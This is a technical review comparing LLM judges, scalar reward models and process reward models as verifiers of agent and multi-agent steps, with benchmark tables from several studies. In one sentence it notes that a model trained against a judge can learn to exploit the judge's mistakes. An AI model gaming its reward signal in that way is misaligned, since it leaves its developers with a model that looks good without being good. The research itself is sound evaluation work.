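| Reward for the overall verdict | 74.9 | 54.3 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.7 | 65.8 |

Rewarding only the overall verdict made the judge's verdicts more accurate but its written reasons worse, so the reasons can't account for all of its accuracy. STEP-GRM improved both the reasons and the verdicts. Compared with rewarding the overall verdict alone, it raised accuracy on the criteria by 11.5 points and overall accuracy by only 1.8 points.

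FARE-20B may have a similar weakness, because its developers also selected for correct verdicts rather than sound reasoning. A judge's plausible explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its verdict. This also applies to GPT-5-mini's solution to the divisor problem, although the correct calculation supports the ranking.

STEP-GRM's results don't show whether writing out its reasoning helps a judge, because Chen and colleagues compare it with scalar reward models that have different base models and training data. Their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 87.2 on RewardBench, behind a 27-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model at 93.8. On RM-Bench, which penalises models for being swayed by style, the judge led 75.7 to 67.3.

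*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested the effect of written reasoning by using judges with 4 billion parameters, with or without it, to supply the reward for training another model. Among judges with no special training, those that reasoned in writing produced the model with the higher peak rating. Among judges trained for the task, those that gave only an answer produced the better model, with a peak rating of 961 compared with 803 for those that reasoned in writing.

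Supplying a training reward differs from choosing a continuation because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Still, the result suggests that written reasoning may matter most for judges without special training, such as GPT-5-mini in *MAS-ProVe*.

### When the same PRM beat the judges

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against a general advantage for judges. Its benchmark, JETTS, tested ten trained judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on outputs from eight models. It also included Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that came last in *MAS-ProVe*.

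In one task, the verifier picked from ten finished responses to questions in mathematics, coding and instruction following. In another, it guided a beam search on mathematics and coding problems, where each step was one line of the solution. It ranked ten partial solutions, kept the best five, and received two continuations of each.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much a verifier helped with

h = (p_verifier − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

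Here p_greedy is the model's score when it always chooses the most probable next word, p_verifier is its score with the verifier's help, and p_oracle is its score with perfect choices. If these are 60%, 64% and 80%, h is 0.2. A negative h means the model scored lower with the verifier than with its greedy answer.

| Verifier | Finished responses | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 |
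| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Best outcome reward model | 0.113 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The best judges beat the outcome reward models at choosing finished responses. In beam search, every judge did worse than the process reward model (PRM), even though the judges were told that the response might be unfinished and asked to consider whether it was likely to lead to a correct solution. *MAS-ProVe* cites the result for finished responses as support for generative verifiers, but its own experiments were closer to the beam-search setting.

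The PRM was by far the best in mathematics and also gave decent results in coding, which its training didn't cover. Its narrow training therefore didn't make it useless when one model was writing a solution line by line, which makes it more likely that something about multi-agent runs hurt its performance in *MAS-ProVe*.

Other differences could also explain the reversal. The judges in JETTS date from 2024 and didn't have GPT-5-mini's training in long reasoning. Some of the mathematics problems were also much easier than AIME, and several of the models solving them came from the Qwen family, whose solutions the PRM had trained on. Testing GPT-5-mini as the judge in the same beam search would help separate these explanations.

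Zhou and colleagues also tried completing each partial solution before showing it to the verifier. If judges struggled mainly because the work was unfinished, completing it should have helped them all. In mathematics it helped seven of the ten judges and the PRM, but in coding it helped only five judges and hurt the PRM. Judges that were good at judging finished responses tended to benefit, while weaker ones often did better with the shorter, unfinished text.

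Written critiques don't seem to have made much difference. SFR-Judge 70B can write them and Skywork-Critic 70B can't, yet the two performed about equally well on both tasks. They also differ in training, so this is only a rough comparison. Overall, having a model revise its response using a judge's critique never beat both choosing among samples and keeping the original greedy response. Some critiques praised flawed responses for being easy to follow, and others criticized minor points of style in correct ones.

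### How much does size matter?

If size explains the judge's lead, larger judges should do better, and small judges should have no advantage over scalar models of similar size. JETTS supports both predictions. The 70-billion-parameter Skywork judge was more than four times as helpful as the 8-billion-parameter one at choosing among finished responses. None of the 7- or 8-billion-parameter judges matched the best outcome reward model on average.

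The judge's size relative to the model it helps also mattered in mathematics, where judges about a tenth as large made results worse on average. In coding, relative size made no clear difference.

JETTS also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a prompted judge with no special training. The *MAS-ProVe* outcome reward model is from the same Llama family and has the same number of parameters. The prompted Llama did about as well as keeping the greedy response, so prompting a model of this size doesn't necessarily beat training it to give scores.

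*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar pattern across several benchmarks of human preferences. Scalar models did better than generative ones at 7 or 8 billion parameters. Generative models improved substantially as they grew to 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion. Chen and colleagues' results also show no clear advantage for small generative judges. An 8-billion-parameter version of FARE averaged 78.0 on their two benchmarks, compared with 79.1 for ArmoRM, a scalar model of the same size.

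Much of the judge's lead over the outcome reward model in *MAS-ProVe* would therefore probably disappear if the judge had only 8 billion parameters. But a larger scalar model might not close the gap if size helps a verifier mainly by improving its written reasoning.

*Generative Verifiers* is an exception. Its verifiers that wrote out checks beat scalar ones at all three model sizes, the smallest of which had 2 billion parameters. They had trained for this kind of problem, which may be why they didn't need to be larger.

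Size can't be enough by itself, because the PRM in JETTS beat judges ten times as large.

### Seeing the candidates together

If the advantage comes from comparing candidates, the same judge should do worse when it rates them one at a time. Zhou and colleagues found that comparing pairs of responses worked better than rating each one from 1 to 5, except on one coding benchmark.

*RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, both starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The generative model was much better at ranking responses, but only marginally better when the two models supplied scores for reinforcement learning. *RRC* attributes the smaller advantage to a mismatch between training the model to state a preference and using it to give a score.

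Both results fit the idea that part of the judge's lead in *MAS-ProVe* came from seeing all three candidates. But comparison doesn't guarantee a better choice. In JETTS, nine of the ten judges compared pairs during beam search and still did worse than a PRM that scored each partial solution separately.

The ratings in JETTS also produced many ties. Judges often gave top marks to many responses, and the most lenient gave all ten the same rating. A system then has to choose among the tied responses at random. Comparing pairs avoids most of these ties, but a finer scale would too, so the problem is unrelated to whether a judge sees other candidates.

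### Finer scores from a general-purpose model

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduces ties by using information that an ordinary rating throws away. When a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and normally only the most probable one counts. The method uses the average of all the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

R = Σ p(g) φ(g)

Here p(g) is the probability of score level g, and φ(g) is the numerical value of that level.

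Suppose a judge rates the two calculator steps from the ticket problem on a scale of 1 to 5. For candidate A, it assigns 80% probability to a score of 5 and 20% to a score of 4. For candidate B, the probabilities are 55% and 45%. The most probable score is 5 for both, so an ordinary rating produces a tie. The probability-weighted averages are 4.8 and 4.55, which puts A ahead.

The full method uses 20 levels and averages over repeated evaluations and several criteria. The judge still analyses two trajectories together before scoring them, so the method keeps both the written reasoning and the comparison.

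One test used pairs of agent runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of long command-line tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, a single ordinary rating produced ties in 26.7% of comparisons and averaging 16 ratings cut this to 5.5%, while the weighted scores never tied. A single weighted score was about as accurate as the average of 16 ordinary ratings, and averaging 16 weighted scores raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

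In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. Two runs each produced a faster query, but only one checked the results against those from the original database. The judge compared these two runs 100 times.

| Scoring method | Better run ahead | Tie | Worse run ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
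| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would give about 56 correct choices, so the weighted scores are a real improvement. But they also introduced mistakes, while the ordinary judge was right all 12 times it did not give a tie. For some uses, a tie may be better than a wrong choice.

The scoring method can change which kind of verifier looks better. On RoboRewardBench, the verifier sees videos of two robots following the same instruction and must choose which made more progress. With ordinary scores, a general-purpose model with 35 billion parameters chose correctly 70.8% of the time, compared with 81.4% for RoboReward-8B, a reward model trained on about 45,000 robot episodes. With weighted scores and eight repeated evaluations, the general-purpose model reached 87.4%. RoboReward-8B is much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialised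 training, but the general-purpose model improved without further training.

These results count against Venkataramani and colleagues' suggestion that numbers steer a system poorly because they are "rigid". A judge can reason in writing and then return a finely graded number. The form of the verdict probably matters less than how the model was trained and what it does before giving the verdict.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* also scored unfinished runs after each step, to see whether the scores could track progress. On Terminal-Bench, the rank correlation between step number and score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. Scores therefore tended to rise even in failed runs, although a rank correlation doesn't show by how much. The score may partly reflect how much work the agent has done. That would be a problem when deciding whether to abandon a run, but less of one when choosing between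 candidates for the same step.

The method could also test whether comparing candidates explains the judge's advantage in the six multi-agent systems. The same judge could score each candidate separately, using weighted scores to avoid ties, and then rank all three together. If its lead over the reward models were just as large with separate scores, seeing the candidates together wouldn't be the reason for it.

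## Do specialised models catch up when trained on agent trajectories?

If unsuitable training data held the reward models back, training them on agent trajectories should bring them closer to the judges. Such training does help, sometimes by a lot, but it is less clear whether the reward models catch up. Yazdani and colleagues did not compare MASPRM, the scalar model built most directly for verifying steps in multi-agent systems, with a judge, and the studies that do include a judge mostly concern single agents.

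### How MASPRM gets its labels

MASPRM is trained on the same kind of run it later scores. A team of three or four agents, all copies of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, works on each training question many times, always taking turns in the same order. The only outside information is the final reward for each run, +1 or −1, and nobody labels the individual steps.

If the team simply started over each time, hardly any two runs would share a history, and one run's result says little about any single step. Yazdani and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of alternative agent outputs, with up to three after each partial trajectory. Each pass follows existing branches down the tree, samples new outputs at the edge and lets the agents finish the run. The final reward then goes into the record of every step along the path. After 40 passes, the estimated value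 of an action is its average reward:

Q̂(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a)

N counts the runs in which an agent took action a in state s, and W is the sum of their rewards. To decide which branch to follow next, the search picks the action with the highest value of

Q̂(s, a) + c √( ln(1 + total visits to all the actions) / (1 + N(s, a)) )

The first term favours actions that have worked well, and the second favours actions the search has seldom tried. Yazdani and colleagues set c to 4, which is large for rewards between −1 and 1, so the runs spread widely over the tree.

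In the ticket problem, suppose the search has continued five times from candidate A, the correct calculation, and always reached $14. It has continued three times from candidate B, which contains an error, and the checker repaired it twice. Then Q̂ is 1 for A and (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33 for B. With the second term added, the scores are 3.42 and 3.30, so the next run goes through A. If that run also succeeds, the following one goes through B.

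After the search, a program compares alternative outputs that follow the same partial trajectory. It removes duplicates, ranks the rest by Q̂ and pairs high-ranked outputs with low-ranked ones, keeping at most eight pairs per question. A and B would make one such pair. MASPRM is a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and a scalar output, trained on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

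Some pairs will be in the wrong order. If A really leads to the right answer 95% of the time and B 70% of the time, then with five visits to A and three to B, B would score higher in about 9% of searches. In another 27% the two would tie and the pair would be dropped. Pairs from later steps are less reliable, because 40 runs spread evenly over three options per turn leave about 13 visits for each output of the first agent but fewer than two for each output of the third.

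The labels do capture how the rest of the team affects a step's outcome. The continuations come from the agents that will act next, so a checker's repairs count towards a step's value. This deals with both kinds of distribution shift, the unfamiliar transcripts and the changed target. A small mismatch remains because the search steers later agents towards promising branches, which makes the values somewhat higher than in an ordinary run.

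### What the training achieved

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH), a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU) and a logical reading test (LogiQA). In the step-by-step rows, the system samples five outputs at each turn and keeps one. *MAS-ProVe* used a similar method with three outputs. The tree-search rows use ten passes per question.

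| Method and scorer | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no scorer | 47.2 | 31.0 | 48.4 | 32.5 |
| Majority vote over five runs | 63.4 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 35.4 |
| Step by step, policy likelihood | 55.0 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 35.9 |
| Step by step, MASPRM 1.5B | 63.4 | 38.5 | 58.7 | 36.1 |
| Step by step, MASPRM 7B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 72.4 | 44.1 |
| Tree search, policy likelihood | 62.5 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 36.5 |
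| Tree search, outcome model 1.5B | 66.8 | 45.3 | 66.2 | 40.2 |
| Tree search, MASPRM 1.5B | 69.8 | 47.3 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| Tree search, MASPRM 7B | 82.9 | 51.8 | 75.2 | 45.5 |

Policy likelihood is the average log-probability per token that the acting agent's own model assigns to an output. It is a fairly weak baseline because it measures the agent's confidence, and an agent can be confident in a mistake. The 7-billion-parameter MASPRM beats this baseline by an average of 13.4 points, the paper's headline gain, in each of the step-by-step and tree-search settings.

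Much of that gain depends on the scorer being larger than the agents. In the step-by-step setting, the 7-billion-parameter scorer averaged 60.1% across the four tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, which is the same size as the agents, averaged 49.2%, little better than the 48.5% from a majority vote with the same number of agent calls. On MATH, the smaller scorer did worse than policy likelihood.

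The larger scorer may simply know more mathematics than the agents. Yazdani and colleagues don't report how well Qwen2.5-7B performs alone, which would help settle this. They do compare the guided team with other single models, but some of those baselines look odd. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.2% on GSM8K, well below the 54.8% for a 3B Llama.

The outcome reward model is a cleaner comparison because it is the same size as the small MASPRM and was trained on the same runs, but using only their final results. In tree search, MASPRM beat it by 2 to 3 points on every test. When both chose among five finished runs, the outcome model matched MASPRM on LogiQA and beat it by up to 1.2 points on the other tests. Step labels seem to help with unfinished work, as one would expect, but the benefit is not large, since the outcome model already achieved nearly two-thirds of the small MASPRM's average gain over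 policy likelihood in tree search.

Training on pairs also helped. When Yazdani and colleagues instead trained the 7-billion-parameter model to predict Q̂ directly, its tree-search score fell from 82.9% to 73.3% on GSM8K and by about a point or less on the other three tests.

### Other questions, other agents, other arrangements

To see whether MASPRM needs retraining for every task, Yazdani and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and used it on another. On GSM8K, the tree search scored 73.6% with a MASPRM trained on MATH, 82.9% with one trained on GSM8K, and 62.5% with policy likelihood. They also tested the reverse transfer and transfers in both directions between MMLU and LogiQA. In all four cases, MASPRM kept between 54% and 59% of the gain over policy likelihood that it would have had if trained on the target benchmark. They didn't try a transfer from mathematics to general knowledge,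 which would be closer to using a mathematics PRM to judge web searches.

Changing the agents reduced MASPRM's performance less. Without retraining, it beat policy likelihood by an average of 10.4 points in tree search with 3-billion-parameter Llama agents.

The GSM8K experiments also compared three ways of organising the team. In the first, the agents plan, solve and verify. In the second, they criticise a first solution and revise it. In the third, two agents solve the problem independently and another picks an answer. Without a scorer, these arrangements got 47.2%, 54.4% and 56.2%. With MASPRM guiding a tree search, they got 82.9%, 81.4% and 80.9%, so the scorer evidently worked with all three.

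That is encouraging, given how much the right score can depend on later agents. But every one of these teams has four members and ends with an agent that can correct the others, so the right score probably didn't change much. A harder test would use teams without that final agent.

The MASPRM tests all use short questions with checkable answers and a fixed turn order within each test. No agent searches the web or runs a program. MASPRM is good evidence that a scalar model can learn to guide a team when trained on that team's runs, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5-mini would have done as the judge in the same role.

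### Picking the right tool call

Agents that use tools give a verifier different things to check, such as whether a call has the right arguments. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 decision points from four existing tests of tool use. For each one, the verifier receives the task, the history, descriptions of the tools and two possible next actions, and has to pick the correct action, so guessing would score 50%.

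The wrong actions come from real attempts. For some tests, a model proposed an alternative action at one step of a known solution. For others, an agent attempted the whole task, and when it failed, a language model used the reference solution to find the first wrong step and write a better one.

The table gives accuracy for some of the 17 models. The average weights the four tests equally.

| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
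|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 67.0 | 50.8 |
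| Math-Shepherd PRM | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The mathematics PRMs score almost exactly at chance on average, as does Web-Shepherd, a PRM that Hyungjoo Chae and colleagues built in 2025 for agents that navigate websites. Web-Shepherd was trained on agent data, so training on one kind of agent does not necessarily help with another. The individual scores are further from chance than the averages suggest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29.7% on GTA, far enough below 50% that it was probably responding to something in the wrong answers, such as their length or wording.

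Small general-purpose models did no better. Qwen3-4B, prompted as a judge, averaged 49.4%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 44.8%. The results for models of this size give no reason to think that judges handle tool use better than reward models do.

The three ToolPRM models are versions of Qwen3-4B trained on 542 of the paired actions, taken from BFCL and ToolSandbox. ToolPRM-Base learned to name the better action directly. ToolPRM-CoT first learned to write reasons by imitating explanations from GPT-5-mini. ToolPRM-GRPO was trained with reinforcement learning, making several attempts at each case and being rewarded for those that chose correctly.

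These models read both actions together and choose one, and none has a scalar head. They are therefore closer to trained judges than to the reward models in *MAS-ProVe*, and their success does not show whether a model that scores candidates separately would do as well.

Li and colleagues write both that the large general models lead overall and that the specialised ToolPRM-GRPO outperforms them. ToolPRM-GRPO does have the higher average, by 3.5 points over Claude Haiku 4.5, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL, where it scored 86.4% after training on other cases from the same test. Across the other three tests it averages 76.0%, while the three large models average 84% to 85%. On GTA and ToolTalk, which none of the ToolPRM models had trained on, ToolPRM-GRPO scored 84.7% and 73.3%, and all but one of the large models' individual results are above 84.7%.

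Even so, it is impressive that a model with 4 billion parameters comes this close to GPT-5 after training on a few hundred examples. The training method mattered at least as much as the data. The next table shows separate averages for the two tests that supplied training cases and the two that didn't.

| Model | BFCL and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 34.0 | 64.9 |
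| ToolPRM-Base | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 70.4 | 56.0 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 78.2 | 79.0 |

The two models trained by imitation improved greatly on the familiar tests but did worse than the untrained model on the unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning improved performance on both kinds of test. Li and colleagues suggest that imitation encourages a model to pick up patterns peculiar to the training set. Training on agent steps can therefore narrow a verifier's abilities as well as broaden them. So if a judge still beat a reward model trained on agents' work, that would not refute the training-data explanation.

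The BFCL results deserve some suspicion. Of the 14 models with no training on this test, 13 scored below 50%, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had helped to vet the labels. Those two and Gemini 3 Flash voted on whether the action labelled correct was in fact better. Li and colleagues kept the cases where all three accepted the label, discarded those where all three rejected it, and had people check some of the rest. If anything, this filtering should have favoured the models that voted.

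The low scores are probably partly due to BFCL's tools having rules that are easy to miss. In an example from the paper, an agent has to copy some files into a folder. The rejected action gives the copy command a file path, which looks sensible, but this version of the command only works on files in the current folder, so the agent must change folders first. A few hundred training cases could teach a small model such rules, which would be useful for these tools but wouldn't give it a general ability to judge steps.

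The labels are probably not just wrong, because accuracy on them predicted how much a model helped the agent. When Li and colleagues used various models to pick one of eight attempts on BFCL and GTA, those with higher accuracy on the labels produced larger gains, and those below 50% often made the agent perform worse.

### A scalar model that beat a judge

An earlier paper, *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, February 2025), compared a scalar model trained on agent trajectories with a prompted judge, and the scalar model performed better. Both were built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so size can't explain the difference.

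They trained the scalar model much as Yazdani and colleagues later trained MASPRM, using tree searches by a single agent in an online shop, a simulated household and a set of science experiments. The scalar model learned to predict the value of each state instead of ranking pairs. The judge had no special training.

The table covers six kinds of task that the scalar model wasn't trained on. In the first comparison, the verifier had to identify which of two intermediate states was further along, as measured by subgoals the benchmark's makers had marked. In the second, it picked one of five finished attempts, and the figure is the agent's average score on the task.

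| Task | Better state, scalar (%) | Better state, judge (%) | Best of five, scalar | Best of five, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (household) | 77.0 | 65.7 | 70.6 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text games) | 64.9 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 20.3 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 65.4 | 70.7 | 33.3 | 22.9 |
| Maze | 94.7 | 65.8 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| Tool queries | 72.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 83.1 |
| Tool operations | 57.9 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 41.9 |

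The scalar model was better at comparing states on four of the six tasks, even though it scored each state alone and the judge saw both together. Seeing both evidently did not make up for the judge's lack of training. Xia and colleagues used only pairs of states that differed by more than 0.3 on a progress scale from 0 to 1, so these comparisons were fairly easy, and a verifier choosing between near-identical steps faces a harder problem.

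Across the study's nine tasks, the agent averaged 52.7 with its single most probable attempt, 61.5 with the attempt chosen by the scalar model, and 52.1 with the attempt chosen by the judge. The judge did best on tool queries, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of those tasks.

Unlike MASPRM, this scorer also helped agents far larger than itself. It raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent from 62.4 to 74.9, though all its training data came from an 8-billion-parameter agent. So a scorer doesn't have to be more capable than the agents it scores. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent, however, the score on tool queries fell from 80.0 to 48.3, even though the average rose by 7.2 points.

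Training the scorer on agent trajectories had little effect on mathematics. Its selections lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 81.1% to 79.1% and raised it on 500 MATH problems from 48.4% to 49.2%. Mathematics PRMs similarly fail on tool use.

AgentRM shows that a scalar model can steer agents better than a judge of equal size after suitable training on agent trajectories, and that some of this ability transfers to unseen tasks. This doesn't overturn the result of *MAS-ProVe*, because AgentRM's judge was a small, older model, and such judges also do badly in other comparisons.

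### A score left over from reinforcement learning

Most developers already train their agents with reinforcement learning, and this may make a separate reward model unnecessary. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score called progress advantage, which compares how likely a model is to take an action after reinforcement learning with how likely it was before. An action that training made more likely is presumably useful.

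The mathematics is short. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for success but penalises it for drifting away from its reference model, the version that training started from. If β is the weight of this penalty, the best possible model satisfies

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a model takes action a in state s, Q* is the expected future reward after that action, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

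β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q*(s, a) − β log Z(s)

The last term equals V*(s), the value of the state before the action, so the right-hand side is Q* − V*, the advantage of the action. This differs slightly from the advantage defined earlier because Q* and V* also include the penalty for drifting.

Suppose the reference model writes candidate A with probability 0.6 and candidate B with probability 0.3, and reinforcement learning has changed these to 0.8 and 0.1. With β = 1, A scores log(0.8/0.6) ≈ 0.29 and B scores log(0.1/0.3) ≈ −1.10. A correct but unusual tool call whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.05 would score 1.61, even though the model still rarely makes it. Scoring by confidence alone would give such a call a low score, and Oh and colleagues show an example where this happens.

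Earlier methods used the same ratio to recover the reward for each step, but that works only if an action completely determines what comes next. Customers and search engines can reply to the same action in different ways. The ratio can still recover the advantage in these cases because Q* already averages over the possible replies.

The formula is exact only for a perfectly trained model and its true reference. Oh and colleagues used published models, with an earlier published version as the reference, usually the one from before any fine-tuning. To check how much this substitution matters, they trained a small model themselves on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Selecting one of 128 attempts by score found a successful attempt in all 64 puzzles with the true reference, but beat random selection by only 4.1 points with the substitute.

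The main test was to choose one of eight finished attempts on four benchmarks of tool use, shopping and customer service. The table shows the average success rate for two agent models.

| Agent (success rate in %) | Random choice | Progress advantage | WildReward 8B | ThinkPRM 7B | ThinkPRM 14B | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-4B | 33.1 | 38.8 | 33.1 | 30.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 |
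| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 67.5 |

Progress advantage achieved about half of what a perfect choice would. WildReward, an outcome reward model trained on conversations between users and chatbots, did no better than chance.

ThinkPRM, the generative model that outdid scalar PRMs on mathematics, did not do well on agents' work. Its larger version gained at most half a point over a random choice, and its smaller version did worse than random. ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, and its written reasoning didn't make up for that. This is some of the better evidence that specialised models do poorly on agents' work because of their training data.

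About three-quarters of progress advantage's gain over a random choice comes from the shopping and airline tasks. On the other two benchmarks, it did no better than letting the agent make a single attempt with its most probable words, and sometimes did worse. Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining the scores of thousands of tokens into one number and reported the best for each setting, so these results are optimistic. Progress advantage still ranked first on average when they used the same method for every setting.

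Oh and colleagues also compared progress advantage with AgentPRM, a PRM trained for the same task to predict both how promising a step is and how much progress it makes. In their reproduction, trained on the shopping benchmark, AgentPRM's choices succeeded in 33 of 100 tasks, compared with 31 on average for a random choice and 35 for progress advantage. Differences of two tasks mean very little, but the PRM's small gain over random choice, despite its specialised training, suggests that labelled agent trajectories don't automatically produce a good scorer.

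A judge appears only in a different experiment, where the verifier had to predict whether finished customer-service runs had succeeded. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, so guessing gets 0.5. On runs from four agent models, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.64 for airline tasks and 0.82 for retail tasks, while progress advantage averaged 0.78 for airline and 0.69 for retail. Each scored higher in four of the eight combinations of agent and task.

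When Oh and colleagues held the method of combining scores constant, the judge had the better average rank. The airline results are also very uncertain because they come from 50 tasks. For the Gemma agent, where progress advantage had its largest lead, the 95% intervals were 0.72 to 0.97 for progress advantage and 0.44 to 0.78 for the judge. The comparison looks like a draw with a slight edge to the judge, which is still a strong result for progress advantage because it needs no training of its own and generates no text.

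This is further evidence that a single number can be informative enough to guide an agent. The method needs the exact probabilities from both versions of a model, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-5-mini. But it can score another model's work. Gemma4-4B predicted which airline runs by two Qwen agents would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

### What a verdict costs

A judge takes longer to run than a scalar model, mainly because it writes its assessment one token at a time. Yazdani and colleagues measured an average of 0.16 seconds per MASPRM score and 18.94 seconds per agent call on GSM8K.

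With four agents and five candidates at each turn, a question takes 20 agent calls, or about 379 seconds if they run one after another. Scoring every candidate with a reward model adds 3.2 seconds, less than 1%. The time for a generative judge wasn't measured, but one that wrote as much as an agent does would take about 19 seconds to rank the five candidates. Doing this at every turn would add 76 seconds, or 20%. Comparing every pair of candidates instead would take ten judge calls per turn and triple the total time. A judge much larger than the agents would take even longer.

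The scalar model needs more of its computation up front, for training. MASPRM's training data for GSM8K required 40 search passes on each of 7,100 questions, or nearly a million agent calls at about 3.4 calls per pass, the rate in the ten-pass searches. Fine-tuning the larger scorer then took up to 72 hours on eight GPUs. A developer who wants a few thousand verdicts on a new system would do better with a judge, but training a scalar model could be worthwhile for millions of verdicts on a stable system, especially since MASPRM still worked after some changes to its agents.

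There is little direct evidence on how judges and specialised scorers compare when choosing between the same agent runs, partly because of cost. Oh and colleagues left the judge out of their best-of-eight experiment because it was too expensive to call. That experiment produced more than 7,000 trajectories, while predicting success involved fewer than 700.

Trained judges can be cheaper to run than the large general models. Li and colleagues estimate that ToolPRM costs much less, because the price depends mainly on the size of the underlying model. Progress advantage does not require generating new text; each of the two models only has to process the trajectory.

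Developers have nonetheless been moving towards judges where they can spare the computation. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that follows written criteria, and Kimi K3's used a judge that ranks candidates in a tournament of paired comparisons. In both cases the judge supplies rewards for training a model, where a bad score can do lasting damage, so the extra computation may be easier to justify than at every step of every run. The paper proposes a general-purpose decision model that reads the options and returns a probability for each in a single pass. It supplies rewards for individual steps without training on step labels, and it avoids the long written check that makes a judge slow.

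## How well do judges locate errors in labelled trajectories?

A judge can outperform a reward model and still make many mistakes. Researchers measure how many by having people label the steps of recorded runs and checking how often the judge gives the same labels.

### Labels for every step

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models each attempt 200 tasks that require tools, drawn from HotpotQA, GAIA, BFCL and τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. Each attempt used a single agent, giving 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps in total.

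Experts gave each step one of three labels: +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. For example, following a sensible link that turns out to be dead counts as 0, but trying it again usually counts as −1.

A wrong step gets −1, and so does every later step that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In the ticket problem, candidate B would get −1, and so would a checker that accepted its $15, but a checker that redid the subtraction and reported $14 would get +1.

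Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have nudged them towards the same answers. A separate group then relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. A judge that matched the labels on about 85% of steps would therefore do about as well as another person.

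Fan and colleagues prompted 20 language models to label whole trajectories. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly (%) | First error located (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 72.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |
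| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3 | 40.2 |

The best judge comes close to the human figure on individual steps, but it located the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The carry-forward rule helps explain the gap. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 10 and never recovers, so that steps 4 to 10 are all labelled −1. A judge that assigns −1 only from step 6 onward gets eight of the ten labels right but misses the first error. On the longest quarter of trajectories, first-error accuracy fell by between 11 and 22 points, depending on the judge.

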